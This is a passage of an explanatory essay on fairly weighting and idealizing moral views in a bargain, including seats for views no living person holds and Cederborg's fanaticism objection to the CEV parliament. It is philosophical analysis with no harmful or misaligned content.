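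Another limitation is that adherents don't yet hold the idealized view, so it need not sound like them. The organizer can still test whether an outside idealizer understands the current view before she revises it. Later, some adherents could study the same new evidence and write their own revised view, which the organizer could mix with the idealizer's. If other adherents consistently find the idealizer's version harder to imagine accepting, she has probably distorted the view. Finding it just as easy to accept would be weaker evidence that she was faithful, because readers in the party study were too ready to believe that statements were real. Adherents may also favor a version that is too extreme, since people exaggerate their own side's views.

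### Comparing, logging and scoring

The organizer can also give the same record to two idealizers with opposed views, have them work separately, and compare the results. Corrections that both make are unlikely to come from either one's bias. If a welfare advocate and a nature lover both conclude that rare birds thrive on managed land, the organizer can be fairly comfortable changing that value. Where the results differ, the organizer can run the bargain with each version and ignore the difference if the outcome is the same.

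This check misses errors that both idealizers share. In the questionnaire study, liberals, moderates and conservatives all underestimated how much conservatives care about harm, so an idealizer from each group could have made the same mistake. Keeping only the corrections that both accept also lets a stubborn idealizer block good ones.

If the idealizer logs every correction with the reason for it, a critic can ask whether the same reason would change other views too. An idealizer who dismissed love of untouched places as mere sentiment but kept pity for deer should have to explain the difference. The critic can also undo one correction at a time. In the land example, the welfare sympathizer changed all three of the nature view's values. Undoing only the change to wild land, or only the change to managed land, still leaves all the land settled. Undoing only the change to settled land leaves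 all of it managed. So the critic can focus on the sympathizer's reason for thinking that nature lovers would stop minding towns.

The direction of the corrections is also a clue. If each were equally likely to move the nature view toward the welfare view or away from it, all ten would move it toward the welfare view only about once in a thousand times. But corrections often share a source, and one false belief about animals could explain all ten. A log can't show arguments the idealizer never thought of, unless a rival is allowed to add entries. The reason given for a correction may also not be the real one, even if the idealizer believes it.

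The last check ignores the idealizer's reasoning. Once the parties reach a bargain, the organizer scores it by the view as its adherents hold it. If the bargain scores well by the idealized view but 0 by the view as held, as in the land example, the seat has stopped serving the people who gave it its weight. This check is easy to run and hard to fool as long as the original record of the view is accurate, but it doesn't show why the score is low.

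### When a correct idealization looks like capture

Some idealizers will object that the checks are unfair. If their own view is right, then people who reason well about other views should end up close to it, and an honest idealization will look the same as one that remakes a view in the idealizer's image.

When an idealized version of another view ends up close to the idealizer's own, that is evidence for her view, but only to the extent that her method is unbiased. Suppose a welfare advocate gives her view an even chance of being right. If it is right, an unbiased idealization of the nature view ends up close to hers 80 percent of the time, and if it is wrong, only 10 percent of the time. A biased idealization ends up there 90 percent of the time whether or not her view is right. If she is sure that her idealization is unbiased, convergence should raise her confidence from 50 to 89 percent.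 If she thinks there is an even chance that it is biased, her confidence should rise only to 63 percent. If checks reduce the chance of bias to 10 percent, it can rise to 82 percent. So even an idealizer who expects to be right has a reason to want the checks.

The checks also distinguish corrections of fact from takeovers fairly well. The table compares two reasons for raising the value that nature lovers place on settled land. Either reason could result in all the land going to towns.

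| Check | "The rare species you want to protect thrives in towns" | "If you thought longer about starvation, you would accept towns" |
|---|---|---|
| Would the idealizer accept the same treatment? | Yes, if nature lovers corrected one of her factual mistakes | Probably not, if they prescribed long walks in the forest |
| Would adherents accept it on hearing the reason? | Most probably would, once they saw the evidence | Many probably would not |
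| Would a nature lover make the same correction? | Yes | Probably not |
| What would the log contain? | A fact that anyone can look up | A forecast of years of thought |
| How does the bargain score by the view as held? | 0 | 0 |

The final score is the only measure that doesn't distinguish them, so a low score should prompt an inquiry and not automatically cancel the deal.

Moral arguments are harder to check. If an abolitionist idealized the view of Joe, the farmer who defends slavery, the result would fail almost every check. Joe would reject it, another defender of slavery would not reproduce it, and the bargain would score badly by Joe's present view. Yet the abolitionist would be right about slavery. The checks measure whether adherents and opponents can follow a correction, which they may fail to do even when the correction is right.

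We can learn more from adherents who have already met the argument. Oesterheld thinks many people would judge nature differently if they understood evolution and wild animal suffering. Biologists are a rough test of this because they understand evolution well. He notes that many, if not most, of them seem to care about conservation, and that two popular biology textbooks appear to endorse it. This is some evidence against his prediction, but it isn't decisive. People who love nature may be more likely to become biologists, and they may not have thought systematically about its moral value. As far as he can tell, neither textbook covers wild animal suffering.

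A planned experiment could avoid some of these problems. The idealizer would write down in advance how she expects nature lovers to respond to an argument. The organizer would present the argument, along with the best replies, to a random half of a sample of adherents and compare the two halves some months later. If the adherents move as she predicted, she has good evidence that her idealization follows their view and not just hers. A persuasive argument can still be a bad one, so opponents should be able to check it for tricks. No experiment can test a claim about what people would think after fifty years of reflection.

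An idealizer who is sure of such a claim can use it to adjust the weights. If the bargain includes views because they might be true, a good argument against the nature view is a reason to give the welfare view more weight, not to rewrite the nature view. Suppose the argument moves the organizer from 50 percent confidence in each view to 70 percent in the welfare view and 30 percent in the nature view. If she changes the weights to match, the nature view keeps a 30 percent share. If she instead turns the nature view into a copy of the welfare view, the welfare view in effect gets everything, although she still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is wrong.

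## Seats for views that no living person holds

Most checks on an idealizer rely on living adherents, so they fail when nobody holds the view. But an organizer who seats views because they might be true has no obvious reason to require adherents, so she needs another way to decide which unheld views to seat and how much weight to give them.

### How a view can lack adherents

Some moral views have no living adherents. Probably nobody now believes everything a Sumerian priest believed 4,500 years ago. Other views outlive the people who held them. Arbital uses the late physicist Leo Szilard as an example of someone whom coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's plan for basing an AI's goals on humanity's idealized wishes, would leave out, but plenty of living people may still share most of Szilard's outlook. One commenter on Arbital imagines an old-fashioned man who wants equal weight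 for every human who has ever lived. That would add weight to Catholicism, which has many dead adherents, and would also give weight to creeds that have no living ones.

Other views have no adherents yet. Forethought expects that some people will enhance their bodies, or move their minds into computers and then redesign those minds. Such people could come to care about things that nobody cares about today.

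Idealizing a view can also produce one that none of its adherents hold. In the land example, the welfare sympathizer's version of the nature view ranked wild land last, and no actual nature lover agreed with it. That version started from living people's beliefs, so those people can at least judge the first few steps of the idealization.

There are also merely possible views, which nobody has held and nobody seems likely to adopt. Oesterheld gives the example of the view that only the number of paperclips matters. Anyone can invent endless others by replacing paperclips with something else.

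Sometimes a view seems to have no adherents only because nobody has named it. Oesterheld describes research by Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana or many more atheists. Participants tended to support a change if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Its expected effects on wealth, technology and crime mattered much less. Oesterheld knows of no explicit discussion in moral philosophy of a theory that judges outcomes by people's virtue in this way. He warns that participants may have treated good character as a sign of something else, such as welfare. Still, an organizer who looked only at published theories might have missed a view that fits many people's judgments.

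### Reasons for a seat

The truth about morality may lie outside everything people now believe. Forethought thinks the correct moral view, if there is one, would seem alien to most people, and doubts that the forces behind past moral progress would lead people to it. Much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came about because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Engineers may one day design digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who never come into existence can't protest. If the correct view gave great weight to such beings, no movement of victims would spread it.

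Discovering the moral truth might not be enough, since people may not act on it. Forethought adds that if moral beliefs do motivate people, they may avoid learning a truth that would require large sacrifices. A seat would give the correct view some influence before anyone acts on it.

Some seats would also take little from the other views. Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because people should be very unsure which view is correct. The same reasoning applies to easily satisfied views that nobody holds. Suppose one such view holds that the only good use of land is to cover it with giant stone spirals, which have no value on the nature view (N) or the welfare view (W). If the spiral view has a weight of 1 percent and N and W share the rest equally, the weighted Nash rule gives 1 percent of the land to spirals and has rangers manage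 the remainder. N and W each score 0.594 instead of 0.6.

The loss grows with the number of seats given to views that no living person holds. Twenty such views, each with a weight of 1 percent and each wanting a different useless monument, would together take a fifth of the land.

A person's moral parliament can include views that no one holds. Newberry and Ord allot delegates to each theory in proportion to the person's credence in it. In the version Plant (2022) explores in *Wheeling and dealing*, each theory's agent gets a matching share of the person's resources. Neither rule depends on how many followers a theory has. If a philosopher invents a theory and finds it 5 percent likely, it gets five delegates out of a hundred.

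Suppose a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the correct moral view is one nobody has thought of. She may still give little credence to any particular candidate. She can't enter "the unknown view" into the Nash formula, because she doesn't know what values it assigns to wild, managed and settled land. If she invents 1,000 candidates and spreads the 30 percent evenly among them, each gets 0.03 percent, and she has little reason to think the right one is on her list. Her doubt is a better reason to postpone irreversible decisions, such as settling all the land, than to give any one of the thousand a seat.

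### Reasons against a seat

If seats are given out of fairness, leaving out a view that nobody holds wrongs no adherent. This argument is weaker for views that people will come to hold. Arbital would count people who can't take part in politics, including young children, members of tribes that have never heard of AI, and people whose frozen bodies doctors might one day revive, partly because they will be present in the future that the decision shapes. By this standard, future views have a better claim than extinct ones, since their adherents will have to live with the bargain. However, the bargain also influences which views people will come to hold. For example, children who grow up where all the land is settled may never learn to love forests.

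When a seat's purpose is cooperation, giving one to a view that nobody holds is a problem because nobody can return the favor. Oesterheld considers cooperation between distant beings, in which each party helps the others' values in the expectation that those who reason similarly will do the same. He illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary maps of "value space", on which similar views lie close together. On one map, the views that many beings hold form small clusters with empty space between them, so someone who aims at a cluster and misses slightly serves a view that nobody cares about. On the other, such views fill one compact region, so a near miss still helps somebody, though not quite the intended beings.

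Oesterheld says the maps have no factual basis, but he offers some guesses about what a real one would look like. On Earth, many people hold many of the Bible's moral views, and many hold many of the Quran's, but far fewer defend a mixture. He thinks this gap is partly a historical accident, because the Bible could have included a duty to fast in Ramadan. In a large enough universe, beings somewhere would probably hold the mixture.

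How bad a near miss is also depends on how fragile values are. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition and so might replay one wonderful experience forever. Oesterheld agrees that values are fragile but thinks Yudkowsky overstates how fragile, since such a future would still be much better than one full of suffering.

An idealizer who estimates what nature lovers would think after decades of reflection can easily be wrong. If other people hold views close to the one nature lovers would reach, a small error benefits those people instead. If nobody holds such views, the error may use up land without giving anyone what they want.

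*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's response to Oesterheld, is more restrictive and recommends considering only value systems that people can observe on Earth (MSR is Oesterheld's name for cooperation across the universe). Working out how to help three hundred value systems takes far longer than working out how to help three, and each additional party reduces the share of attention that every other party gets in return. People are also best at helping views whose adherents they know.

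A view that no one holds also has no adherents to object to its representative's choices. Nature lovers will complain if their representative agrees to a new town, but no one will complain if the spiral view's representative accepts stone cubes instead. The problem is smaller for extinct views that left texts behind, because scholars can compare the representative's choices with what the adherents wrote. The only authority on a merely possible view is whoever invented it. A welfare advocate could invent a view that also favors towns, argue that it might be true, and gain a second voice in the bargain.

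### Counting heads or measuring confidence

Headcount weighting gives each view a weight equal to its share of adherents, so a view that no one holds gets no weight. This suits a bargain meant to treat people fairly, but it is a poor guide to the truth, because a view's popularity depends on conquest, birth rates and who preached first, as well as on its merits.

CLR suggests an intermediate approach, which would start with the number and influence of a view's proponents and then narrow the differences between views to correct for accidents of history. Surveys of people's moral intuitions could help show how popular each view would have been without those accidents. In a wider survey, a view that few people profess but many people's judgments support, like the one in Bain and colleagues' research, might gain considerable weight.

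Credence weighting does not depend on how many people hold a view, but someone has to supply the credences. In Newberry and Ord's model, they belong to the one person making the decision. A bargain between groups has no single decision-maker. If the organizer used her own credences, the result would depend on her moral opinions, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to prevent when he refused to let programmers write their own morality into an AI.

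She could average the parties' credences instead. Suppose 60 nature lovers and 40 welfare advocates each estimate how likely it is that N, W or some specific unheld view is correct.

| | N | W | Unheld view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences of each nature lover | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Credences of each welfare advocate | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Weights by headcount | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Weights by average credence | 52% | 43% | 5% |
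| Weights if welfare advocates claim to be certain | 48% | 49% | 3% |

Averaging people's credences gives the unheld view a weight that comes from living people's doubts, so nobody outside the bargain has to vouch for it. But people who admit doubt reduce the weight of the view they favor. If the welfare advocates claim to be certain of W, it gets the most weight, even though they are the smaller group. To discourage exaggeration, the organizer could collect the credences before anyone knows what they are for, but some people really are certain, and averaging would still reward their dogmatism.

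### Splitting a view in two

Whichever source the weights come from, dividing a view into versions should not make it more powerful. Suppose N and W each have a weight of one half, and someone splits W into two identical halves. If each half gets half the weight, the Nash product is the same as before:

N^½ × W^¼ × W^¼ = N^½ × W^½

Here N and W stand for the two views' scores. The bargain still puts all the land under management, and both views score 0.6.

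If the organizer instead gives each half a full seat, there are three equal seats, and the product becomes:

N^⅓ × W^⅓ × W^⅓ = N^⅓ × W^⅔

W now has twice the weight of N instead of the same weight, though no one has changed their mind or joined either side. The rule settles one sixth of the land, N's score falls to 0.5, and W's rises to about 0.67.

Newberry and Ord make the same point with delegates. Suppose someone has 90 percent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten varieties, and 10 percent in egoism. If she followed her favorite theory, she would become an egoist, because each variety of utilitarianism has only 9 percent. In a parliament it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or each variety has nine, as long as the varieties agree about the choice at hand.

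This property can also help to justify the weights. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes a result by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten about two bargainers who are unsure of each other's circumstances. Each bargainer may be one of several types, each with a probability. One of their conditions is that splitting a type into two identical types and dividing its probability between them must not change the outcome. Together with several other conditions, this implies that the bargainers should use the Nash rule and weight each type by its probability. The proof doesn't cover bargains between moral views, but its weights are shares of a fixed total, as credences are.

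Unheld views make the issue pressing because they are easy to invent in large numbers. A welfare advocate could describe a hundred variants of W, each with a slightly different opinion about caves. Under headcount weighting the variants would add no weight, and under credence weighting they would share W's existing credence, but with one seat per view, together they would far outweigh N.

### A parliament that includes fanatics

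Even with sensible weights, giving a seat to a vicious enough view can do harm. The best-known example concerns coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital suggests that the AI could settle disagreements between people's extrapolated wishes with a parliament like Bostrom's, in which delegates can use their limited influence on the issues they care about most. One advantage is that animal lovers would not need to seize control of the process, because most people would gain little from hurting animals and a small group that strongly objects could prevent it.

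Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows that the same mechanism can empower people who hate. Every person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and vote on what kind of AI to build. As in Newberry and Ord's version, they wrongly expect a lottery to decide the vote. A tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They aren't bluffing. The bargaining then goes as follows:

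1. The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for the maximum punishment, since even a few votes seem to give it a chance.
2. The other delegates believe this too. They would rather accept a lesser punishment for certain than risk the maximum.
3. The fanatics' delegates prefer a very likely lesser punishment to a very unlikely maximum one, so they agree.
4. Most delegates vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

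The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can imagine something far worse. The delegates' belief in the lottery has a real effect, even though the lottery never takes place.

In a note that he added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and put numbers on it. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create hell for everyone else. To the other 99 percent, a good future is worth 1, no future at all is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. The disagreement point, or baseline, is a lottery that makes one randomly chosen person dictator. To the 99 percent it is worth:

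0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

This is less than 0, so the 99 percent would rather let the other 1 percent use all the world's resources in return for a promise of no hell than face the lottery. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV.

The same calculation works for groups of any size. If a fraction p of the seats represent views that favor hell, the baseline has negative value for everyone else once hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a good future is good. This threshold is 99 when p is 1 percent and 999 when p is 0.1 percent. One reader of Cederborg's essay imagined five people, one of them a sadist, dividing cake and spankings. The other four would give up all the cake if being spanked were more than four times as bad as having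 cake is good.

These figures measure how much the majority might concede, not how much a particular bargaining rule would require. Suppose the 1 percent would also accept monuments to their creed. They value a future full of monuments half as much as hell, and everyone else values such a future at 0. With weights of 99 and 1 percent and a random-dictator lottery as the baseline, the weighted Nash rule gives them about 3 percent of the future for monuments. If they care only about hell, no deal can make both sides better off than the lottery, so hell keeps its 1 percent chance.

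### Choosing another baseline

The lottery gives the people who want hell a threat that they could never carry out. Doing nothing is a better baseline for the majority because it is worth 0 to them. In the monument example, the Nash rule would then give the fanatics 1 percent of the future instead of 3. But dropping the lottery creates a problem for an AI parliament. Cederborg notes that if the delegates expected the option with the most votes to win, any united majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

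Another possible baseline is the worst result available to each party. This baseline lets options that nobody wants affect the outcome, as an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. Abdullah is choosing which of four projects to fund. He splits his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all species and one that counts only humans.

| Project | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
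| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Wiping out a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal credence in both theories and sets each theory's baseline at the worst of its four scores, which gives −50 and 0. Cash then has a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project has 65 × 9 = 585, so cash wins. But both theories rank the rat experiments below cash. If he ignores the experiments when setting the baselines, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest, the baselines become 10 and 0. Cash now scores 0 × 10 = 0 and the disease project scores 5 × 9 = 45, so the disease project wins. The all-species theory does better because the experiments no longer lower its baseline.

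Seating a view that no one holds could undo this repair. If Abdullah adds a view on which the rat experiments are the best project, he can no longer dismiss them as worse for every party. The all-species theory's baseline drops back to −50, even if the new view has only a tiny weight.

The baseline could also be what the parties would really do without an agreement. Then an unheld view can do no harm and has no bargaining power of its own, because nobody would act on it. The living parties could also walk out, so seats for unheld views will last only as long as living people want to keep them. Treutlein calls a bargain stable if no group of parties could all do better by leaving and making a separate deal, and shows that the Nash solution sometimes fails this test. With twenty useless monuments on a fifth of the land, N and W score 0.48 each, but they would each get 0.6 from a deal between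 themselves.

### Whom to let in

How much unheld views add to the danger of fanaticism depends on the admission rule. Living people who want hell for everyone else are probably rare, but such views are common among merely possible ones, because for every view on which people should flourish there is another on which they should suffer. If the organizer admitted all possible views with equal weight, the two kinds would balance, and the random-dictator baseline would have negative value if hell were even slightly worse than a good future is good. Credence weighting greatly reduces the danger, since hardly anyone thinks that universal torture might be right. But even a credence of 1 in 10,000 makes the baseline negative if hell is more than 9,999 times as bad as a good future is good. Under headcount weighting, unheld views add no danger, though living fanatics still do.

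Cederborg proposes filtering preferences instead of views. In his example, a preference about a person counts only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or if that person approves of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics keep their seats, but they can no longer use the threat of punishment to extract concessions.

Cederborg says the problem arises because Steve, in a parliament of billions, has no meaningful influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. His follow-up essay, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that the same weakness affects any AI designed to do what a group wants.

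The filter also works on hateful unheld views, whatever their weight, and it would stop the farmer Joe from using his seat to demand slaves. Its boundaries are less clear than Cederborg's example suggests. Some fanatics sincerely believe that punishment saves the soul, and would describe torture as concern for the heretic. A woman who wants the man who robbed her to go to prison may have no concern for his well-being, and he won't approve of her demand, so the filter could block ordinary demands for justice. It also doesn't affect strange but harmless views, such as the one about stone spirals.

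A stricter rule would admit an unheld view only if living people sponsor it with part of their own weight. Arbital treats animals similarly, giving them no votes but letting people who care about them use some of their influence to protect them. A nature lover who thinks an extinct creed might be right about sacred groves could give it a tenth of her weight. She could then correct the creed's representative and keep its side of a deal, and inventing new views would not increase anyone's total influence.

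The sponsorship rule would exclude a correct view so alien that nobody would sponsor it, and the possibility of such a view is what makes seats for unheld views most appealing. But a more generous rule would not reliably help it, because an organizer who also found it alien could not tell it apart from the stone spirals.
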